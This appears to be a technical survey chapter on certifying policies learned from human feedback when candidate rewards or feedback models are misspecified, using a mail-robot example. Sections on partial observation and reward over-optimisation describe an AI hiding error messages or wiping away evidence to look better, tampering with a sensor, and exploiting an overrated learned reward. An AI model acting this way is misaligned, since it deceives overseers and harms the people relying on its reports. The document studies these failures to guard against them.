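A robot can look for signs that the true intent is missing from its candidates by estimating how well they explain what a person does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this by inferring the confidence parameter β together with the weights, instead of fixing β beforehand. If a candidate explains the person's behaviour, a high β fits best. If none does, the behaviour looks random under all of them, and a β near zero fits best. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification. If it continues instead, its belief over the weights hardly moves,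 because feedback carries almost no information when β is near zero.

In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidates were 19 weightings of three features: the speed of the motion, the distance to the table and the distance to the laptop. β had nine candidate values from 0.01 to 100.

| What the participants tried to do | Was it among the robot's features? | What the robot inferred |
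|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β for the right weighting in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low β for every weighting |
| The same, from another starting position | No | For some demonstrations, high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

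The third row is the most worrying for a certificate because the robot was confident and wrong. From that starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. Other participants took paths that ignored the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. In the fourth row, the robot had the right feature, but people lowered the cup gradually, while the best path under the robot's formula goes straight down to the table.

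Physical corrections need an answer almost immediately, so the team used a shortcut. When a person pushes the arm with force u, the program computes the smallest push u* that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and estimates

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2)}$$

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. If someone pushes the arm mostly sideways and brings it slightly closer to the table, a small downward push would have done the same, so the estimate is low and she probably wanted something else. The team collected pushes from another 12 people whom they had told what to correct, and used these to learn which estimates are typical when the robot does or doesn't have the relevant feature. The robot then scales each update by the probability that it has understood the push.

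In a user study with 12 participants, this method led to significantly lower regret than a fixed β when people corrected something outside the robot's features, but made no significant difference when they corrected something its features covered. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. These ratings are consistent with the method's limits, since it keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction but cannot teach it what the person meant.

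The mail robot is a harder case. Suppose the evaluator applies the team's nine values of β, all equally likely, to the mixed feedback without splitting it by meeting. The routes tie under w = 1, so w = 1 fits equally well at every β, and a rule that raises an alarm only when β appears low under every candidate is not triggered. But w = 0 and w = 3 are no longer nearly impossible, because a careless operator might make ten choices of each kind. The belief becomes 22%, 60% and 18% for w = 0, 1 and 3, so "always long" has zero regret with a probability of only 78%, and the 95% certificate fails. The evaluator has avoided a false certificate, but she now suspects a careless operator and still doesn't know about the meetings. For the morning feedback, w = 3 fits very well with a high β, so the method changes nothing.

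A demonstrated path through a room can look unlike anything the candidates would produce, but when a person picks between two routes, either choice is fairly ordinary under at least one candidate, which makes it harder to detect that the true intent is missing. Bobu and colleagues expect the same difficulty whenever the candidate set is very flexible, because some candidate will then explain almost any single input. They conclude that the robot needs a lot of feedback, varied enough that no single candidate can explain all of it. They also point out that a low β could mean either that a goal is missing or that the model of how people choose is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses errors in the model of how people choose.

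### Checking predictions against new feedback

An evaluator can also hold back part of the feedback, predict it from the belief, and compare the predictions with the operator's choices. The result depends on which measure she uses. A common one is the log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability she gave to the choice the operator made. For the mixed feedback, the belief gives every choice a probability of 50%, so its log loss is 0.693. This is exactly the expected loss under w = 1, so the check passes.

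To catch the omission, the check has to use something the candidates ignore. One way is to train a flexible predictor on everything in the log, such as the time, the day and the building's calendar, and see whether it predicts the held-out choices better than the belief does. A predictor that had learned the operator's habits during meetings would have a log loss of 0.09. Its advantage of 0.60 is the divergence for w = 1 in the table above, which is how much an ideal predictor can gain over the best candidate. If meetings always start at ten, the log does not need to include the calendar, because the time of day would work almost as well. An evaluator who tries many variables will find some patterns by chance, so she should confirm them with fresh feedback.

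No such check works on the morning feedback. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for causal models. Two such models can make the same predictions about all observed data but different predictions about what would happen if someone changed part of the system. If the situations that would separate them never occur naturally, held-out observations cannot show which model is wrong.

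To remedy this, their program keeps a set of candidate models, runs an intervention on which the remaining models disagree, and discards those that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining models agree on every intervention up to a chosen cost. If the true model was in the set at the start, every remaining model now agrees with it on all those interventions, and this agreement is what the program certifies. If no model remains, the true one was never in the set. A belief gives no such signal, because rescaling always makes its probabilities sum to one.

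The team used this method to find out what image-recognition networks respond to when a digit's colour is correlated with its size. Reaching a certificate took an average of 13.6 edits per image, and every certificate held if the candidates included a correct description of the network. But some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. Certificates covering interventions on that unit could then be void without anyone noticing, because the stopping rule depends only on whether the surviving candidates disagree, and they all shared the same mistake. Twenty random interventions refuted 69% of these certificates, which makes them a useful safeguard, but they would still miss almost a third.

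The mail robot's evaluator has the same blind spot if she picks questions by how much the candidates disagree. All three predict that a meeting makes no difference, so she would have no reason to ask during one. Asking at random times is less efficient but can expose an error that all the candidates share. Even if meetings took up only a tenth of the day, the chance that none of 20 randomly timed questions fell during a meeting would be 12%. A single short choice during a meeting would be a clear warning, since its probability under w = 3 is 1.8%.

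### Adding the missing feature

Once the evaluator suspects that meetings matter, she can add a feature for them. If she pairs each w with a loss of either 0 or 8 points for passing a meeting, she has six candidates. When she starts again with equal priors, the mixed feedback puts 99.9% of the belief on the right one. This time she can correctly certify "long, except during meetings" as having zero regret.

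For the morning feedback, the new feature is useful because it shows the evaluator that she needs to ask about meetings. The two candidates with w = 3 predict the same choices and end up with 50% each. "Always long" has zero regret under only one of them, so its certificate correctly fails. If she asks and the operator picks the short route during a meeting, the right candidate rises to 98%.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could move to a richer set of candidates whenever its confidence is low under all the current ones. They also warn that even complex models may miss something, and that a robot that keeps rebuilding its candidates may overfit the latest feedback. An evaluator who invents a feature to explain a pattern in the operator's choices should therefore test it on other choices. Adding features also requires more feedback, because the evaluator has to estimate each new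 weight from the operator's choices.

### Keeping some probability for "none of these"

The evaluator could instead allow for an incomplete list by reserving 5% of the prior for "none of these", which philosophers of science call the catch-all hypothesis. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of the feedback under each hypothesis, and the catch-all doesn't specify one. That probability would be an average over all the unlisted specifications, weighted by how plausible each one is. The evaluator can't compute this average without already knowing the missing candidates.

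She can use a stand-in, but the answer depends on which one she picks. In the table, the three values of w split the remaining 95% of the prior equally.

| Stand-in for "none of these" | Its probability after the mixed feedback | Its probability after the morning feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Every choice is a coin toss | 13.6% | 0.00002% |
| One unknown rate of long choices | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Separate unknown rates with and without a meeting | 99.9% | 1.1% |

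Each unknown rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The third stand-in makes the omission very clear in the mixed feedback, but only because the evaluator has already thought of meetings. After the morning feedback, all three stand-ins fall well below 5%, because w = 3 predicts the choices better than any of them. The evaluator would take this as evidence that her list is complete.

The catch-all doesn't assign a score to any policy either, so to be safe, she has to count all of its probability toward the chance that regret exceeds ε. If she also keeps that probability fixed, a reserve of 5% caps every certificate at 95% confidence. This is crude, but it avoids treating good predictions as evidence that no specification is missing from the candidates.

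Bobu and colleagues use a version of the catch-all for physical corrections. Their robot considers the possibility that none of its features explains a push, and treats the effect of such a push as random noise around its current path. The method has some empirical basis, since the team had pushes labelled by whether they concerned a missing feature. But the team had left those features out on purpose, and real omissions may not look similar.

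Some philosophers avoid the catch-all by comparing only the named hypotheses, because the catch-all's unknown prediction cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. That is enough for choosing between w = 1 and w = 3, but a certificate states an absolute probability, which also depends on the catch-all. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that the catch-all's probability is often large. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory available when the same evidence also supported a later theory that nobody had yet thought of. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. An evaluator could learn from her own record in the same way. If one in ten of her past certificates failed because the operator wanted something nobody had listed, reserving 5% for the catch-all is too little.

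### A bound that keeps improbable candidates

An evaluator can do more about possibilities that she can name but considers unlikely. Bengio and colleagues study a safeguard that blocks an AI agent's action if the probability of harm is too high. This probability depends on a theory of how the world works, and nobody knows which theory is true. Going with the majority of theories can mean overruling the true one. Using the most pessimistic theory's estimate is always safe, but it can block nearly everything, so they consider only the theories that are still plausible given the data.

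Their simplest bound is for independent observations. Write P(τ) for the current belief in theory τ and h(τ) for the probability of harm under it. The cautious theory τ̃ is the one with the largest product P(τ)h(τ). With enough data, the true theory τ* becomes the most probable one, and then

$$P(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau)\;\ge\;P(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*)$$

Dividing by P(τ*) shows that the cautious theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true one. The result doesn't give the amount of data needed, so a user cannot tell when the bound begins to hold.

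A second bound holds from the start and does not need independent observations. Its derivation has four steps:

1. Consider 1 divided by the belief in the true theory. Each observation multiplies this number by the probability that the whole belief gave the observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave it. If the true theory generates the data, the average of this ratio is at most 1, so the number does not rise on average.
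2. By Ville's inequality, a positive number that does not rise on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the belief in the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.
3. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.
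4. The highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is then at least as high as the true one.

The same argument works with regret in place of harm. For the mail robot with its original three candidates, equal priors and δ = 5%, α must be just under 1/60, or 1.7%. After one long choice, w = 0 has 7% of the belief and stays in the set, so the bound for "always long" is 2. After two long choices, w = 0 has 1.2% and drops out, so the bound falls to zero. The 95% value at risk gives the same two bounds, but this guarantee is stronger because it holds for each kind of operator on the list, not just on average over the prior.

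The difference matters for the earlier prior of 2% on w = 0, which allowed a 98% certificate for "always long" before any feedback. The cautious bound requires α to be below 0.1%, and w = 0 is again ruled out only after two long choices. An operator with w = 0 makes two long choices in a row only 1.4% of the time.

The cautious bound is especially useful for the morning feedback. Suppose the evaluator gave the operator's real preferences a prior of one in 10,000. After 20 long choices, their probability is about 0.03%, so a 95% certificate excludes them. The cautious bound needs an α below 0.0005%, which keeps them in the set, and it correctly gives a possible regret of 4 on every trip during a meeting. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of theories, one in which an outcome is harmful if harm happens and another in which it is harmful if a sensor records harm. No observation can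 distinguish the two while the sensor works, but the set retains both, so an agent could avoid a first act of tampering with the sensor.

Being this cautious can rule out every route. If the short route were disastrous during meetings under another candidate with the same small prior, the morning feedback would not refute that candidate either, and no route would pass. A longer list of candidates makes this worse, because protecting every candidate requires setting α below δ times the smallest prior.

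The team's experiment shows the same trade-off. An agent chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 candidate reward vectors with equal priors, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.005%. With α close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a safeguard that averages over the belief. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually produced an underestimate.

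In every episode, the true reward vector was one of the 1,024 candidates, as the bound requires. If the true theory has a prior of zero, no positive α is small enough, and the guarantee no longer holds. With the original three candidates, the mixed feedback leaves only w = 1 in the set, and the cautious bound gives zero regret for "always long", as the ordinary certificate does. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, a belief that excludes the true theory concentrates on the theories closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so even the most pessimistic of these may be too optimistic. They hope that future bounds will work with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong before they take a risk. An evaluator might then only need to think of the possibility that someone is in a meeting, without completely specifying what the operator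 wants.

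## When the feedback is biased or misread

Even if the right specification is on the list, the evaluator learns about it only through the feedback model. Suppose the mail robot's operator has w = 3. She sends the robot by the long route five times and by the short route once, when she presses the wrong button. The table shows the belief for three values of β, starting from equal priors.

| β | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 | Probability that "always long" has no regret | Probability that "always short" has no regret |
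|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.2% | 20.4% | 73.4% | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 99.9% | 48.8% |
| 5 | almost zero | over 99.9999% | almost zero | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With β = 5, an operator with w = 3 would choose the short route about once in 485 million trips. An operator with w = 1 chooses at random, so she would produce this sequence of six choices one time in 64. The evaluator therefore concludes that the operator is indifferent and certifies "always short", whose true regret is 4. Any β above about 1.8 is enough to certify it at 95%. With β = 0.25, the evaluator assumes so much carelessness that even "always long" narrowly fails.

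Brown and Niekum tested random slips like this one, as did Trinh and colleagues. People also make errors that follow a pattern, and no value of β describes those.

### Goals and biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer who sees only a person's behaviour cannot separate what she wants from how irrationally she pursues it. Their "planner" is whatever turns her reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. The proof assumes the observer already knows her whole policy π, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

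1. A planner p and a reward function R explain the policy if p(R) = π.
2. Every reward function is part of some such pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.
3. By a result of Everitt and colleagues, whatever policy a robot then follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.
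4. The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Running the planner on its reward gives π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
5. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π. One combines a reward of zero with the planner that always produces π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
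6. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner minimise instead of maximise, turns any explanation into another that fits equally well and is about as simple.

The mail-robot example illustrates the last step. An operator who always picks the long route may dislike carpet and be choosing the better route, or she may enjoy both delay and carpet and be choosing the worse one. Under the second explanation the signs are reversed, so the short route scores 10 and the long one 6. If the evaluator gives both explanations the same prior, they remain equally probable after a thousand long choices, and "always long" has a 50% probability of a regret of 4.

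Nobody would take the second explanation seriously, but the reason for rejecting it does not come from the operator's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann express the point as a formula:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

Bayes' rule requires the left side, which can't be computed without P(p), a prior over planners. A feedback model supplies this prior. For example, the Boltzmann model with a fixed β gives all the probability to one planner.

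Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results depend on using a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. But the sign reversal alone shows that a preference for simplicity cannot replace assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few will be enough.

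### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much an observer can infer from modest assumptions. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That assumption still allows the sign reversal, so they add one of two others: either the person is close to optimal, or the observer knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

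If the person's goals are known for some tasks, the program first trains a neural network on those tasks to predict her actions from a map and a reward function. It then keeps the network fixed and, for each new task, adjusts the reward function until the predictions match her actions. If no goals are known, the program learns the network and the reward functions together while pushing the network towards optimal behaviour.

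The demonstrators were simulated people crossing a grid. Some gave in to small rewards on the way to a large one, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning how the demonstrators planned could lead to better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network used to learn this planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, which worsened the inferred rewards far more than learning the bias improved them, even when the program had access to known goals. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, systems should combine data with what is already known about human biases. Better networks could make learning the bias more useful, but some assumptions would still be needed.

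A bias that the evaluator knows about can even be useful. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the evaluator can't tell from her choice which one it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which lets the evaluator identify it.

### How much a small error matters

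No model of a person is exact, so the evaluator needs to know whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a pessimistic answer and an optimistic one, both about the single reward function that best fits the demonstrations.

The pessimistic result applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of demonstrations, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but has different probabilities at precisely the recorded actions. Changes at a few isolated points barely affect her overall behaviour, but the inference uses only those points. The squared error in the inferred reward can then exceed half of the largest possible squared error. A real person is unlikely to have biases at exactly the recorded angles.

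The optimistic result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters θ change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ* is the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred reward, π* is the person's real behaviour, π̃ is the assumed behaviour, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

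The bound depends heavily on c, and it weakens as the evaluator assumes a more reliable operator (a larger β). For the mail robot, with w between 0 and 3, the factor 2/c is 28 when β = 1 and almost ten million when β = 5. At β = 5, the operator makes practically the same choices at w = 2.5 as at w = 3, so a tiny error in the model can hide a large error in w.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor, but this bound is loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.89 mistaken for 0.9, the bound is 9.1, while a model that picks among the five actions at random never has a divergence above 1.6.

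Their experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In grid worlds, the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they misjudged the engine or were still learning to play. In every case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The reward error fell as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards a policy that imitated these players. However, each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which makes it harder to mistake one reward for another.

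Skalse and Abate ask which errors are harmless with unlimited data and no limit on the possible rewards.

| Assumed model | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None; it can't recover the ranking even without errors |
| Boltzmann | Any, as long as the best actions remain the most probable in every situation | A wrong β |
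| Maximum causal entropy (the person values reward plus some randomness) | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

According to Skalse and Abate's longer analysis, a wrong β can be tolerated because it multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. The mail robot's three candidates don't allow this rescaling, which is why the example of the single slip seems to contradict that tolerance. If w could take any value, the best fit to the six choices would be 1.80 with β = 1 and 1.16 with β = 5, and the long route would be better in both cases. But the estimated regret of "always short" would fall from 1.6 to 0.3, low enough to pass at ε = 0.5. So an error that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged can still invalidate a certificate stated in minutes.

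A wrong discount factor is more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

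Potential shaping shows how a small error in the assumed discount factor can matter a lot. It adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the person's discount factor, and this bonus never affects her choices. Suppose she discounts by 0.99 but the evaluator assumes 0.98. The bonus no longer cancels, and each arrival at s′ adds an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′) to the evaluator's total. If Φ(s′) is 10, the extra is only 0.1 points. But her behaviour puts no limit on Φ, and if Φ(s′) is 10,000, the extra is 100 points, which could outweigh everything else she cares about.

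The same holds if the evaluator is slightly wrong about the outcomes of actions. Suppose a lift works 90% of the time, and a reward function adds 1 point when it works and subtracts 9 when it fails. The average is zero, so these points don't affect the operator's choices. If the evaluator thinks the lift works 89% of the time, the average becomes −0.1, and multiplying both point values by 1,000 makes it −100.

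These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. A candidate set that contains only minutes and carpet squares excludes these hidden bonuses, and Skalse and Abate accept that such a restriction can solve the problem if the set still contains the true reward. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, which rules out the hidden bonuses from the start. They also criticise their use of the distance between parameters to measure error, because that distance can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

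Their own measure can be too strict for a certificate. Operators with w = 0.99 and w = 1.01 prefer opposite routes, and their choices are almost impossible to tell apart, but mistaking one for the other lowers the score by only 0.02 points per trip. With a short list of candidates, the evaluator can change the feedback model and recompute the regret, so she doesn't need either general result.

### Options the person never considered

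A feedback model also includes an assumption about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

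They sort such mistakes by whether the best option was really available to the person, and by how her options relate to the ones the robot assumes. They tested each class on 24 simulated cases, in grids with lava and a goal. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the person's real options, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | Options the robot assumes | Mean regret |
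|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Only some of hers | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | All of hers and more | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some of hers and some others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | All of hers and more | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Some of hers and some others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the means reflect a minority of cases. The highest regret in B3 was 24.7. A1 and A2 mirror each other because exchanging the two sets of options turns one into the other. A1 tended to make the robot overconfident and A2 underconfident, so A1 is more dangerous for a certificate.

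B3 is so harmful because the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot considers. The robot then learns the opposite of what she wants. For example, suppose the mail robot's operator has w = 0 but doesn't know about the short route, so she chooses between the long route and the 8-minute detour. She picks the long route twice. The evaluator assumes that she rejected the short route both times and certifies "always long" as having no regret, with 98.8% confidence. Its actual regret is 2, and her choices give no information about carpet, because neither route she knew about crosses any.

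Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, but asking the operator which routes she knows is a better remedy. Their approach makes B3 less likely, but it would hardly help here. Adding the detour to the evaluator's list turns the mistake into B2, and the confidence only falls to 98.6%. In another of their experiments, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered routes that didn't. That difference alone caused a regret of 0.67.

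### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who compare two runs may not see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. If she assumes nothing failed, training on her feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors.

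In their model, the person sees observations o of a run and forms a belief B about what really happened. She compares the total rewards G that she expects:

$$P(o\succ o')=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot\mid o)}[G]-\mathbb{E}_{B(\cdot\mid o')}[G])\big)$$

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Ordinary RLHF treats her answers as if she had seen the runs themselves. If it has unlimited comparisons and each run always produces the same observations, it learns how good a run looks to her.

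Suppose the mail robot can also cross the carpet and then spend a minute wiping away its tyre marks. The operator has w = 3, sees only the arrival time and any marks, and takes a clean carpet as proof that the robot stayed off it.

| Run | Minutes | Carpet squares | True score | Score as she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 2 | −10 | −10 |
| Long | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Short, then wipe | 5 | 2 | −11 | −5 |

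With β = 1, she prefers the wiped run to the long one 73% of the time. An evaluator who assumes she saw everything finds that w = 0 predicts exactly this rate. If she prefers the wiped run in seven comparisons out of ten, w = 0 gets 98.2% of the belief and w = 1 gets nearly all the rest. The evaluator is then nearly certain that "always short" has no regret, although its true regret is 4. A robot trained to maximise what she sees would wipe the carpet every time, with a regret of 5.

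Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, since the robot's performance looks better than it is. They contrast it with overjustification, in which a system performs worse in order to make a good impression, for example by filling its output with needless detail. They prove that, when observations are deterministic, a suboptimal policy that maximises how good its performance looks must show at least one of the two. They also cite experiments by other groups in which training on partial observations, or with raters short of time, produced deceptive behaviour in language models.

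An evaluator who knows what the operator saw, and what she concluded from it, can correct the likelihood. All three values of w then predict the same 73%, because the operator saw no carpet use in either run, and the belief stays at one third each. Telling the values apart requires other comparisons, such as a short run with visible marks against a long run. Lang and colleagues show that feedback corrected in this way sometimes determines how good every run is, up to a constant, but in other cases the remaining ambiguity allows arbitrarily high regret. The correction improved performance in their small experiments. The main difficulty is that someone has to know the person's beliefs.

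### Feedback from several people or from a model

Evaluators often pool feedback from many people. Suppose 20 people each choose a route once, and half of them have w = 0 and half have w = 3. About 11 will pick the long route. An evaluator who treats them as one person puts 99.998% of the belief on w = 1. As in the meeting example, the evaluator then certifies both "always long" and "always short" as having zero regret. But "always long" has a regret of 2 for half of the people, and "always short" has a regret of 4 for the others.

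Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of problem hidden context, meaning that something that affects people's judgements is missing from the reward model's input. They propose learning a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. A wide distribution can reveal that context is missing, and a system can then avoid options that some people would strongly dislike. They do not establish when the method estimates these distributions accurately.

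Recording who gave each answer would also help, because a few choices per person would separate the two groups. The evaluator could then report each group's regret. Feedback can't settle how to weigh one group's regret against the other's, so the people responsible for the system have to decide. Written rules may reduce the differences between raters, but only if the raters interpret the rules the same way.

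Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons. Clifford and colleagues found that votes cast by one model agree more often than votes cast by different models, which suggests that part of a model's judgement is peculiar to that model. If the model favours long answers, it can do so in every comparison, and a thousand comparisons will mostly make the evaluator more confident about the model's preferences. The model's consistency would also suggest a high β, even if its choices often differed from the operator's. The evaluator should therefore estimate β from a sample of comparisons that the operator has answered herself.

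### Rerunning the certificate

The evaluator can estimate β from tasks whose goal she knows, as in one version of Shah and colleagues' method. Suppose the mail robot's evaluator tells the operator that carpet doesn't matter in a practice building. The short route is then better by 2 points, and the operator picks it in 44 of 50 trials. The estimate of β is ln(44/6)/2, or about 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 1.52.

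She then returns to the five long choices and one short one, and recomputes the certificate under several feedback models.

| Feedback model | Probability that "always long" has no regret | Probability that "always short" has no regret |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.57 | 99.1% | 22.2% |
| β = 1 | 99.9% | 48.8% |
| β = 1.52 | over 99.9% | 87.4% |
| Picks the better route 88% of the time, however large the difference | over 99.9% | 19.8% |
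| β = 1, but overlooks the short route half the time | 73.8% | 90.7% |

The calibration rules out β = 5, which also eliminates the false certificate for "always short". "Always long" passes under the first four models but fails under the last. The practice trials could not have revealed this problem if the evaluator had pointed out both routes beforehand.

The evaluator should report the worst result, 73.8%, so neither policy gets a 95% certificate of zero regret. She can still certify "always long" with ε = 2, because its regret is at most 2 under every candidate. If the operator makes the same six choices again with both routes shown on a screen, the evaluator can drop the last model, and the worst result for "always long" rises to 99.1%. Averaging over the models would give a higher figure than the worst case, but it requires a probability for each model, and Armstrong and Mindermann's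 theorem shows that the operator's choices cannot determine these probabilities without further assumptions.

The worst result covers only the feedback models on the evaluator's list. Calibration assumes that people behave in practice tasks as they do in real ones. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. An operator may also be more careful when she knows someone is checking her answers.

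Some errors affect every model on the list equally. Suppose the operator has w = 3 but has misread the floor plan and thinks the carpet is on the long route. She does well in the practice building and then sends the robot by the short route 20 times in a row. All five models certify "always short" as having no regret, and the robot crosses her carpet on every trip.

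## Relying on the certificate after testing

A certificate covers one policy in the situations the evaluator considered. Its holder will usually train the system further, use it in new places, and count on being able to stop it if something goes wrong. In each case, she may be relying on a result that no longer applies, even if the candidate specifications and the feedback model were right when the system was tested.

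### Further training against a learned reward

Operators who have learned a reward function from feedback often train the system on it, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier policy π_ref, as in RLHF. Full optimisation then gives the relation behind the language-model audits, which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls an exponential tilt:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/T\big)$$

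Here r(y) is the learned reward for a run y, and the temperature T sets how strongly training favours high-reward runs. Training favours them more strongly when T is lower.

Suppose the mail robot's operator has w = 3, and the robot has been taking the long route, which scores −6. Once in 10,000 trips it went through a laboratory instead, which takes only 2 minutes. A learned reward model gives the laboratory route −2, because it has hardly any data on that route. The operator would give it −30, because the robot disturbs experiments. The model scores the long route correctly, so its average error on the recorded trips is 28/10,000, or 0.0028 points, low enough to pass almost any accuracy check.

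| Temperature | Trips through the laboratory | Average learned score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | −6.00 | −6.00 |
| 1 | 0.5% | −5.98 | −6.13 |
| 0.5 | 23% | −5.08 | −11.5 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | −2.00 | −30.0 |

Training steers the policy toward runs that the reward model overrates, however rare they were in the data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues conclude in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low training error does not guarantee low regret. According to Marklund and colleagues, that paper measures regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the long route is the best option here and the laboratory the worst, the robot in the last row has a regret of 0.999 on that scale.

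Mild optimisation allows a guarantee. If training makes no run more than C times as frequent as before, the average error can't grow by more than a factor of C. Under the tilt, C is at most e^(R/T), where R is the range of the learned scores. With R = 4 and T = 1, C is at most 55, so the average error stays below 0.16 points. At T = 0.25, the bound on C is almost nine million, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

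*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* evaluates a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces, rather than by its prediction error on the reference data. The paper's regret bounds also depend on the shape of the true reward near its maximum, where training concentrates the policy.

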